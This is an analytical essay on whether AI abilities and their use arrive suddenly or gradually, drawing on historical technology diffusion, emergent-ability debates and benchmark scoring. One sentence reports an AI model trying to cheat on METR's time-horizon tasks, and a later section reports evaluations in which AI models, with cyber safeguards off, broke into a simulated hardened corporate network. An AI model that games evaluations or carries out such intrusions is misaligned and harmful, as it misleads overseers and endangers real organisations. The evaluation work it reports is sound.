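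Although the change in who does the work is sudden, the time saved still grows gradually. The three steps take 75 minutes at the switch, 47 when p reaches 80% and 33 when it reaches 90%. A firm that tries AI on one step at a time would conclude, correctly for each step, that the system isn't good enough, and would miss both the switch and the time savings.

Demirer and colleagues looked for such chains in data on how people use AI. AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI less in those where the suitable steps were scattered. This supports the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but it is a comparison between workflows and does not show any of them switching abruptly. For one of the two datasets, the researchers also had to use a language model to generate the order of the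 steps, although that order agreed substantially with the recorded sequences they checked it against.

Mollick makes a similar argument about AI products in *The Shape of AI*, where he calls a weakness that holds back a whole system a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. AI systems had been able to summarize documents well for over a year, but they had to build presentations by writing code, and the slides were dull. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro let them draw each slide as a picture, which made their existing skill at summarizing more useful for presentations. Mollick expects many such sudden jumps, partly because AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back.

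When one weakness is fixed, the next one limits how much more useful AI becomes. Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1, with suitable support, reproduced 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 work-years. It could not email researchers for unpublished data or open supplementary files. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to deal with them. If AI has different remaining weaknesses on different tasks, fixing one that the tasks share will let it complete only some of them. Mollick told Sana Labs that AI's abilities mostly keep expanding, and described reasoning models as a sudden exception.

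### When users cannot see where the errors are

A person can also make a single decision about whether to use AI for many tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies systems that are excellent at one task and wrong on another that looks much the same. Gans compares such a system to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres is right to stay off the bridge, even though it looks safe enough in a test that counts each span once.

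In the full model, the system knows the right answers at random points along a line of tasks, and its error grows with the distance from them. A user who can't tell where these points are must either rely on the system for everything or avoid it. What matters is R, the error the user can tolerate divided by the average error. Below R = 1 such a user stays away, and improvements bring no benefit at all. A user who can see the likely error on each task picks the safe ones. Gans's formula gives these shares:

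| R | Tasks given to AI by a user who cannot see the errors | Tasks given to AI by a user who can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 35% |
| 1 | all | 62% |
| 2 | all | 88% |

Reliable warnings about likely errors would lead each person to start using AI earlier and increase their use more smoothly. Without them, each person has one large threshold, though people who tolerate more error will still cross theirs sooner.

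Experience can partly replace such warnings, because users learn which tasks are safe. But Gans shows that users can get stuck using the system only for those tasks. If they get feedback only on tasks they already give it, and learn little from one task about very different ones, they won't notice improvements elsewhere. Those improvements have no effect until someone tries a task that used to fail. Gans's model doesn't include launches or demonstrations, but a widely shared demonstration could lead many people to retry such tasks in the same week, and they might then credit the latest AI model with several years of improvement.

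## Did earlier technologies improve steadily and spread suddenly?

A steadily improving technology can gain users in a rush, but it can also take decades to spread. People who expect a rush often point to history, and the horse is a favourite example.

### The horse and the engine

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025, Jones said that engines appeared in 1700 and got about 20% better every decade for 200 years. For the first 120 years, he said, this made no difference to horses, but between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. "Progress in engines was steady," Jones concluded. "Equivalence to horses was sudden." He then described his own job at Anthropic, where he and other early employees had been answering about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. The company's model, Claude, began to answer some of them in December 2024, and six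 months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions.

If engines improved by 20% a decade, they would have improved 38-fold over 200 years but by only 44% between 1930 and 1950. The replacement of horses by engines would then be an extreme case of a small improvement having a huge effect.

The agricultural census does not support the 90% figure. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) table *Horses and Mules* gives 18.9 million horses and mules on American farms in 1930 and 7.6 million in 1950, a fall of 60%. Horses alone also fell 60%, from 13.5 million to 5.4 million, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. Counting animals per person raises the fall only to 67%. Over the almost forty years from 1920 to 1959, the total number of horses and mules fell 88%.

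The table sets these counts beside two measures of the tractor's progress from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 (pulling power: 1960) | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% |

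Farms lost between 4.7 and 6.3 million animals in each of these four periods, so the decline was close to a straight line. The percentage lost rose from 25% in the 1920s to 61% in the 1950s, mainly because similar losses came out of a shrinking total.

The number of horses in cities did drop abruptly. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the number kept off farms fell 82% in five years, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. City horses were a small minority of all horses, so this drop barely changed the shape of the national decline.

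Decisions about breeding and buying also changed much faster than the number of animals. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. By then horses made up only 15 to 30% of the pulling power farmers were adding. But a horse already on the farm could work for many more years, and the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. The change therefore showed up in counts of living horses a decade or more after breeders had acted on it. Any count of equipment in use can lag in the same way, while figures for new purchases show a change of direction earlier.

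### Why the tractor took so long

Steam engines had not reduced the number of horses. Farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.6 million in 1900. Much of that growth came from the settlement of the West, but there were also slightly more horses and mules per American in 1900 than in 1840. Railways took over long journeys but created many short ones, because horses carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. We can't tell from the census how large this effect was. Jones's argument requires only that horse numbers held steady during the steam age, and in the census they grew throughout it.

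Internal combustion engines replaced horses by powering cars, trucks and most farm tractors. Unlike steam engines, they needed no boiler, and they could be much smaller. A single curve of engine quality from 1700 to 1950 doesn't show the change from steam to internal combustion.

A useful tractor needed more than a good engine. The first gasoline tractors were huge machines modelled on steam plows. They damaged growing crops and could not power the equipment they towed. The Farmall of 1924 solved both problems. In 1932 one manufacturer introduced rubber tires, which let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields. The tires also raised pulling efficiency by as much as half in some uses. Six years later, 95% of new American tractors had them. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for any task, but an index of engine efficiency would have shown little of this progress.

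The tractor took over plowing first, and cultivating and hauling later, so it did not reach "equivalence to horses" on one date. In the meantime, many farmers used both. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) argues that farmers were not slow to buy tractors. Economists had long thought they were, because a tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s. But tractors kept improving, and the labour needed to work with horses became expensive only later. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

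To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers always choose the cheapest mix of horses, tractors and labour, and can rent any of them. The model closely tracks the actual number of tractors. If tractor quality stays at its 1910 level, the model predicts far too few tractors, especially after 1940. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few in the late 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's settings to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years counts as evidence. In the model, horses also disappear faster after 1940 than they actually did.

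The timing of price changes is also evidence against the idea that tractors spread simply because the machine itself crossed a threshold of quality or price. Quality-adjusted tractor prices fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards. Stokey (2018) points out that this early fall did not lead to widespread adoption. A forecaster who looked only at the tractor's quality and price would have predicted it too early.

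Olmstead and Rhode add that horses became cheaper as tractors spread. The real price of a mature horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and falling demand for feed also made horses cheaper to keep. In 1925, only 1.3% of farms in four southern states from Kentucky to Mississippi had a tractor, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920. Tractor dealers in California took horses in trade and shipped them to the South. Manuelli and Seshadri find that horse prices hardly mattered for the country as a whole, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. But their test holds only the purchase price fixed, so it doesn't rule out an effect of cheaper feed.

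An older technology can keep its users for years by becoming cheaper, an option that a grandmaster doesn't have in a chess match.

### Digital cameras

Ethan Mollick's example in One Useful Thing seems to be a clearer case of a threshold. Digital cameras were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, an instant film camera, and then they took over the market "in just a couple of years". Mollick had an AI model transcribe the data from an old PDF, which an earlier model had failed to do that same year.

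Shipment figures from Japan's camera makers, who supplied most of the world, suggest a somewhat slower change. In 1999 these companies shipped about 5 million digital cameras and more than 30 million film cameras. Digital shipments passed film shipments in 2002, at about 25 million. In 2004 the companies shipped about 60 million digital cameras and only about 10 million film cameras. The digital share rose from roughly one in seven to six in seven in five years. That is very fast, but digital shipments grew without a sudden jump, by roughly 40 to 100% each year.

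Whether a resolution threshold explains the switch from film depends on which standard digital cameras are compared with. A standard 6 by 4 inch print at 300 dots per inch needs about 2.2 million pixels (1,800 × 1,200). Consumer digital cameras reached about 2 million pixels around 1999, just before sales took off. But common estimates for 35-millimetre film, which most film cameras used, are 10 million pixels or more. Digital cameras outsold film cameras long before ordinary models reached that level, so a forecast that used 35-millimetre film as the standard would have been years too late.

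The print is the better standard because it is based on what most people did with their photographs rather than on sales figures. Still, it doesn't show that resolution was the cause. Digital cameras were also getting cheaper, more homes had computers to store the pictures, and users could see a photograph immediately without paying to develop it.

### Electric factories and cheap solar panels

Electric power was better than steam for factories decades before most of them used it. The economist Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half only around 1920.

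The electric motors worked, but the factories had been built for steam. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its motion to every machine. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the shafts and belts and gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. The owner could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. For a company with a sound building and a working steam engine, it often made sense to wait until they wore out before switching.

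Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. The gains depended on investment in new factories, which improved on a different schedule from the motors. A performance curve for motors would therefore not have shown when the gains would arrive.

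Solar power is a good test of cost thresholds because researchers can measure both its price and the price of competing electricity. According to Our World in Data, solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The price fell about 12% a year, or about 20% each time the world's total solar capacity doubled. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 and $40 in 2019, while electricity from a new coal plant stayed near $110. Solar became cheaper than coal for new plants around 2013.

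Solar power's share of the world's electricity grew more slowly, in relative terms, after solar became cheaper than coal. If one cost threshold controlled adoption, solar should have taken off at about that time. Solar panels supplied less than 0.2% of the world's electricity in 2010, about 1% in 2015, 3% in 2020 and 7% in 2024. Their share grew roughly sevenfold from 2010 to 2015, around when solar became cheaper than coal, and threefold from 2015 to 2020.

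Part of the reason is that solar panels became worth buying at different prices for different uses. They paid for themselves on satellites in the 1950s, later on remote telephone stations and pocket calculators, and much later on the electricity grid, where their value still depends on sunshine, local prices and the time of day. Governments, notably Germany's, also paid people to install panels before they were competitive. These subsidies led people to buy panels without waiting for the price to fall, and the extra production helped lower it.

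### How common are jumps?

Four cases cannot show how often steady improvement leads to sudden adoption, but larger collections suggest that sudden adoption is unusual. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level of use. In another study, a group of 21 innovations took 15 years. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesel locomotives 25, and hybrid corn 4 to 12 depending on the state. Digital cameras are at the fast end of this range and tractors at the slow end.

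Those studies measure how fast technologies spread. AI Impacts, the research group whose chess data appeared earlier, asked whether performance itself jumps. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities) measures a jump by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 30, the jump would be 15 years. The method leaves out the first example of anything, because going from zero to one would count as infinitely many years of progress.

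The measure requires judgment about how to extend the old trend. For example, AI Impacts estimated the best-known jump in computer chess at four years of progress in one analysis and a little over five in another.

At that stage AI Impacts had verified about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and considered such jumps rare. Its finished survey, published in 2020, covered 37 trends and found ten jumps of more than a hundred years. They included the first nuclear weapons, the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph and a new class of superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without resistance. Many of the trends were included because someone had suggested that they contained a jump, so the share with jumps is probably higher than it would be for technologies picked at random.

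The large jumps in performance in the survey did not reliably bring large jumps in use. Nuclear weapons changed military planning at once, and the telegraph cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from more than a week to minutes, but the *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship. The superconductor of 1987 crossed a threshold that engineers had identified in advance. It worked at 93 degrees above absolute zero, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier materials required. But it was a brittle ceramic that was hard to make into wire, and decades later it still had only specialized uses.

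Solar panels and tractors, by contrast, transformed whole industries without any single jump in performance of that size. AI Impacts offers a reason why even a product that anyone can copy instantly tends to spread gradually. When a better audio player comes out, most people already have one that is slightly worse, so they have little reason to hurry. The argument is weaker when the existing product is not quite good enough for people to use, because then it has no satisfied users to win over.

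### The cases that nobody remembers

Writers choose analogies they can remember, and sudden changes are easier to remember than slow ones. Suppose that out of 100 technologies that improved steadily, 10 spread abruptly, 50 spread slowly and 40 never caught on. If writers recall half of the abrupt cases, a tenth of the slow ones and none of the failures, they will have five examples of each kind of spread, and abrupt adoption will seem to make up 50% of cases instead of 10%.

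The failures matter most, because they are missing from studies of diffusion as well. A technology has to spread before anyone can measure how long it took, so the 265 innovations cannot be used to estimate the chance that an improving technology will spread at all. Fuel cells for cars became cheaper and more durable over several decades, but hydrogen cars still sell in tiny numbers. Battery cars, which were also improving, reached the same customers first.

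Other technologies cross a threshold and then stop spreading. Nuclear power supplied less than 4% of American electricity in 1971, 11% in 1980 and about 20% in 1990, and then stayed there. In 1980 its growth could have looked like a clear case of sudden adoption. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the rise to the oil shocks of the 1970s and the halt to cheaper oil and the cost of storing waste. The oil shocks are a doubtful explanation for the rise, since utilities had ordered most of the reactors before oil prices rose at the end of 1973. Either way, the halt shows that competitors' prices and a technology's side costs can make it uncompetitive again after it has begun to spread.

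Even after choosing a case, writers can change how sudden it looks by choosing where to start and what standard to apply. The decline of the horse looks sudden if the account begins in 1700 and ends with two decades of collapse, and gradual if it begins with the peak in 1920. The digital camera crosses its threshold on time if the standard is a small print, and late if it is 35-millimetre film. For a fairer test, researchers could take every technology whose performance engineers were tracking in some past year, such as 1980, and write down the level at which each should become worth using. They could then follow all of them, including the ones that failed.

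## Is a jump in the ability or in the way it is measured?

The rise of the digital camera can look early or late depending on which standard is chosen. Tests of AI systems involve similar choices. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether language models gain some abilities suddenly or only appear to because of how the tests are scored.

A smooth average can't show whether the individual abilities improved gradually or suddenly. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and AI switches from always failing to always passing each task on its own day. If those days are evenly spaced over ten years, the average rises by half a percentage point every 18 days. On a chart it would look like a straight line, even though every ability arrived in a jump. Ganguli and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a language model's loss falls steadily while specific skills appear abruptly. Any one task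 is a tiny part of what the model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the total hardly changes.

### Abilities that appeared with size

Their clearest example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

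In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. Some techniques also worked only above a certain size. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only once models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

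A test score that stays flat as models grow can still rise when they grow further. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the problem and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design and about eight times as much computing power.

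However, the model size at which an ability appears can vary. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only very large ones, but another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different approach.

### A ten-digit answer, scored two ways

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Most of the tests gave a model credit only if its whole answer was right. Suppose the correct answer to a sum has ten digits and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As with tasks of many steps, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

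| Accuracy per digit | Correct digits, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 of 10 | 90% |

With partial credit, the model improves steadily from the first row to the last. With all-or-nothing scoring, it seems unable to add until it gets about 70% of digits right, and then it seems to learn quickly. A short test exaggerates the jump. On 100 questions, a model with 50% accuracy per digit would most likely get none right and seem unable to add at all. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

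Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the jumps came from the way ability was measured, using GPT-3 models on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

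The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled in it appeared under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice answers. This alone doesn't show that the rules caused the jumps, because widely used rules would account for many jumps whatever the cause. But for LaMDA, a Google model, the researchers could rescore the same multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answers. When they did, the jumps disappeared. They also made ordinary image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly.

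If we treat each sum as three independent digits, the formula converts the GPT-3 success rates of under 1%, 8% and 80% into accuracies per digit of under 22%, 43% and 93%. That is still a large rise, but the jump from 43% to 93% came with a 13-fold increase in model size. OpenAI had trained no version in between, so the chart could not show whether the change was gradual.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved with model size even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they thought the scoring method only partly explained the jumps. It doesn't explain why the individual steps of an answer improve when they do, and jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

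### Jumps that survive a change of score

Later studies found that some jumps remain even with continuous scores, which give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. It compared ordinary accuracy with two continuous scores, the Brier score and the probability a model gave to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. This doesn't contradict the LaMDA result, since the models and tasks were different.

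A loss threshold cannot explain every new ability either, because reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning, which does not train them to lower that loss.

By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal structure of models.

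The best-studied case is how much the earlier text in a passage helps a language model predict what comes next. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) late in a passage with its loss near the beginning. In one set of models, the benefit rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, just as the models developed components that continue patterns from earlier in the text. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. All-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced this jump, because loss is a continuous measure.

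Such results concern moments within one training run, and developers usually release a model only after training ends. An ability that appears suddenly partway through training can therefore be fully developed in every model the public sees. To claim a jump between released models, researchers need to compare those models.

Some changes that look abrupt result from gradual changes inside the model. Small networks learning a type of arithmetic can do no better than chance on new problems for a long time and then improve sharply. Measurements of their internal workings show that the mechanism responsible was already developing while performance remained at chance. In principle, such measurements could give warning of a new ability. But researchers designed nearly all of them after seeing the finished mechanism, and according to Barez and colleagues, the numerical findings from these small networks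 have not been shown to carry over to large language models.

Some researchers also disagree about which ability jumped. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the reported abilities to memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If so, dozens of separate jumps on a chart could reflect improvement in one shared skill.

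*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws on these disputes to recommend checks for researchers who think they have found a jump. They should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for earlier changes inside the model. Few of the jumps people cite in public debate have been tested in all these ways.

### When only the whole answer counts

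A jump may still matter even if it disappears when partial credit is given. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that only the right answer counts in arithmetic. For example, a payment sent to an account number with nine of its ten digits correct does not reach the right account. For a user who needs every digit right, the last column of the table measures usefulness, and it rises steeply.

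Other users can work with partly correct answers. A translator can fix a draft with one mistake on each page, and would have noticed the improvement from five mistakes to one. The same model can therefore improve suddenly for one person and gradually for another.

Giving partial credit also requires choosing how to measure mistakes. If the right answer is 378, then 376 and 978 score the same when counting correct digits, since each has two, but 376 scores better when measuring numerical error, since it is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600.

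A partial score looks more promising for forecasting because it rises while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero. Someone who saw accuracy per digit rise from 60% to 70% to 80% could have predicted the steep part of the table. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that this may be hindsight. People often discover what a model can do by using it once it is useful, and researchers only then look for a score that had been rising smoothly all along. Similarly, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will jump.

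A few forecasts made in advance offer a better test. Barez and colleagues describe a way to predict when ordinary models will acquire an ability. It involves training small models specially on the task and observing how much sooner they acquire the ability. The method has worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That range is useful to a developer planning its next model, but GPT-3's jump in the ability to add numbers spanned a much wider one.

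### Straight lines and explosions

The choice of vertical axis can also affect whether a gain looks sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the GPT-3 models' all-or-nothing scores on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the score by ten. On that axis, the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes as much space as the rise from 10% to 100%, so the scores appear to climb gradually instead of jumping.

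The same trick works on the two best-known charts of AI progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The first chart suggests steady progress and the second an explosion, but they rest on nearly the same formula. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model with capability C will score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

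on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR uses a curve of the same shape for the chance that a model completes a task, with the logarithm of the model's time horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. Epoch AI publishes C itself, whereas METR converts its logarithm back into minutes. If Epoch AI published e^C instead, its straight line would become an exponential curve and every predicted test score would stay the same. The test results alone therefore cannot show which curve is the true shape of progress.

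METR's estimates for two Claude models show how much the choice of unit matters. It put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. In minutes, the gain was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293. Hardly anyone would accept the gain in minutes as a measure of how much more capable the new model was. But minutes may be the right unit for an employer who wants to know how much work can be handed over at once.

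General AI capability has no natural unit comparable to the metre for distance. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but saying that one improvement was twice as large as another requires a further assumption. Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on such assumptions, unless progress is measured in a unit that matters for its own sake, such as hours of work, money or the number of successful cyberattacks.

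Rescaling the axis doesn't change the order of the models or the date on which a model first reached a given level. A smooth rescaling can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't put a sharp corner in it. The acceleration of 2024, which appears in both series, is therefore not just a result of how the chart is drawn.

The jump could still be partly a product of the tests. Around that time, developers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. METR's time horizon may also have risen faster because models had reached a range, up to about half an hour, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder. If it became easier to raise scores on both series just as the models changed, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. METR (2026) also found that its time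 horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model tried to cheat.

### The simulated company network

A test published in December 2026 showed about as sharp a jump as a test can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break in on every attempt, while its successor GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. The institute's head wrote that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

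The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company.

These figures count only whether a model finished, so they don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports both completed attacks and average progress on an earlier, easier network. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete that simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never did. But Opus 4.6 still completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps (50%), compared with 22 (69%) for Mythos Preview, so the difference was a clear improvement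 rather than a new ability.

Partial results can also correct a misinterpretation of a score of zero. Mythos Preview failed to complete another of the institute's networks, which simulated industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the best available comparison comes from tests with many separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

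| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide and small differences mean little. Still, the older model already had a good deal of the ability, and the newer one roughly doubled its success rate on most of these tests. On Zero Energy, that large improvement appeared as a change from never succeeding to always succeeding.

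All-or-nothing scoring of steady progress probably doesn't fully explain the jump, though. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about one doubling later. If the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, one doubling would raise a success rate of 10% to only 32%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would be very unlikely unless its true success rate was above about 78%.

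Either progress had become much faster than the February estimate, or success on this network depended on something that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked and both newer models had. Models released in the spring had already beaten the institute's projection, which supports the first explanation. The second is also plausible, because a model with hours to work can recover from many mistakes but not from the lack of an essential skill. A step-by-step record of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts would help to decide between them. If the model kept stopping at the same point, one missing skill is the more likely cause.

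The score now also fails to show improvement at the top of the scale, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. But Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median time for a successful run fell from 42.6 hours with the first model to 15.4 with the second, and the median cost from $429 to $168.

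## Does AI become able to do work tasks suddenly or gradually?

Most office work can be partly right, unlike a break-in, which either succeeds or fails. To see how AI improves at ordinary work, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to grade AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). The researchers published preliminary results in April and a much larger revision in July.

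The study contrasts two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding at them. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at many tasks at once. Both versions of the study found a rising tide.

### How workers graded the answers

The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 reviewed 18,786 task descriptions and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned the descriptions into concrete assignments of about 150 words. It rejected any that needed outside information or non-text output. One five-minute assignment was to write three separate restaurant checks for a table of five, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. Another, which counted as a week's work,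 was to design a nine-month training program for future supervisors at a manufacturing company.

Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each assignment. No answer could exceed 700 words. The graders were people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who had at least six months' experience in the occupation. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

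Each grader estimated how long the assignment would take a person and scored the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. An answer scored 4 to 6 if it was useful after editing, 7 if it was usable without edits but only minimally sufficient, 8 if it matched an average worker's work, and 9 if it was better than that. The main results count scores of 7 or more as successes.

### What the two versions found

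The April version drew on 17,205 evaluations covering more than 3,000 tasks, and models succeeded 60% of the time. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took a person ten times as long, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p, fell by 0.31. A drop of that size would lower a 60% success rate to about 52%.

In July, Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 evaluations covering 6,648 tasks, and the curve was slightly flatter, with a slope of −0.27. They also reported that the best models' success rate on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

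The extra data also weakened the clearest exception to the pattern. In April the slope for personal care and service jobs was −0.93, based on 485 evaluations. In July, with 1,770 evaluations, it was −0.39. That was still the steepest slope of the 22 job families. In half of the families, success had no statistically significant link with task length.

### Why the slope matters

METR, whose time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks, fits a curve of the same shape to software and research tasks. In METR's (2026) method, each model typically attempts each task eight times and either passes or fails each attempt. The slope of the fitted curve shows how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

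Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's early data and found a slope of −1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. The difference is probably larger still for a single model, as the ratio of METR's 80% horizons to its 50% horizons implies a slope of about −2. Fitting one curve to strong and weak models together would explain the shallower slope of −1.08, because models that start to fail at different lengths average out to a flatter curve. Combining models does not seem to explain the MIT result, since the curves stayed flat when Mertens and colleagues fitted each model separately.

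The table shows what each slope implies. Its first row assumes the same chance of failure in every minute of a task, as in Ord's original model.

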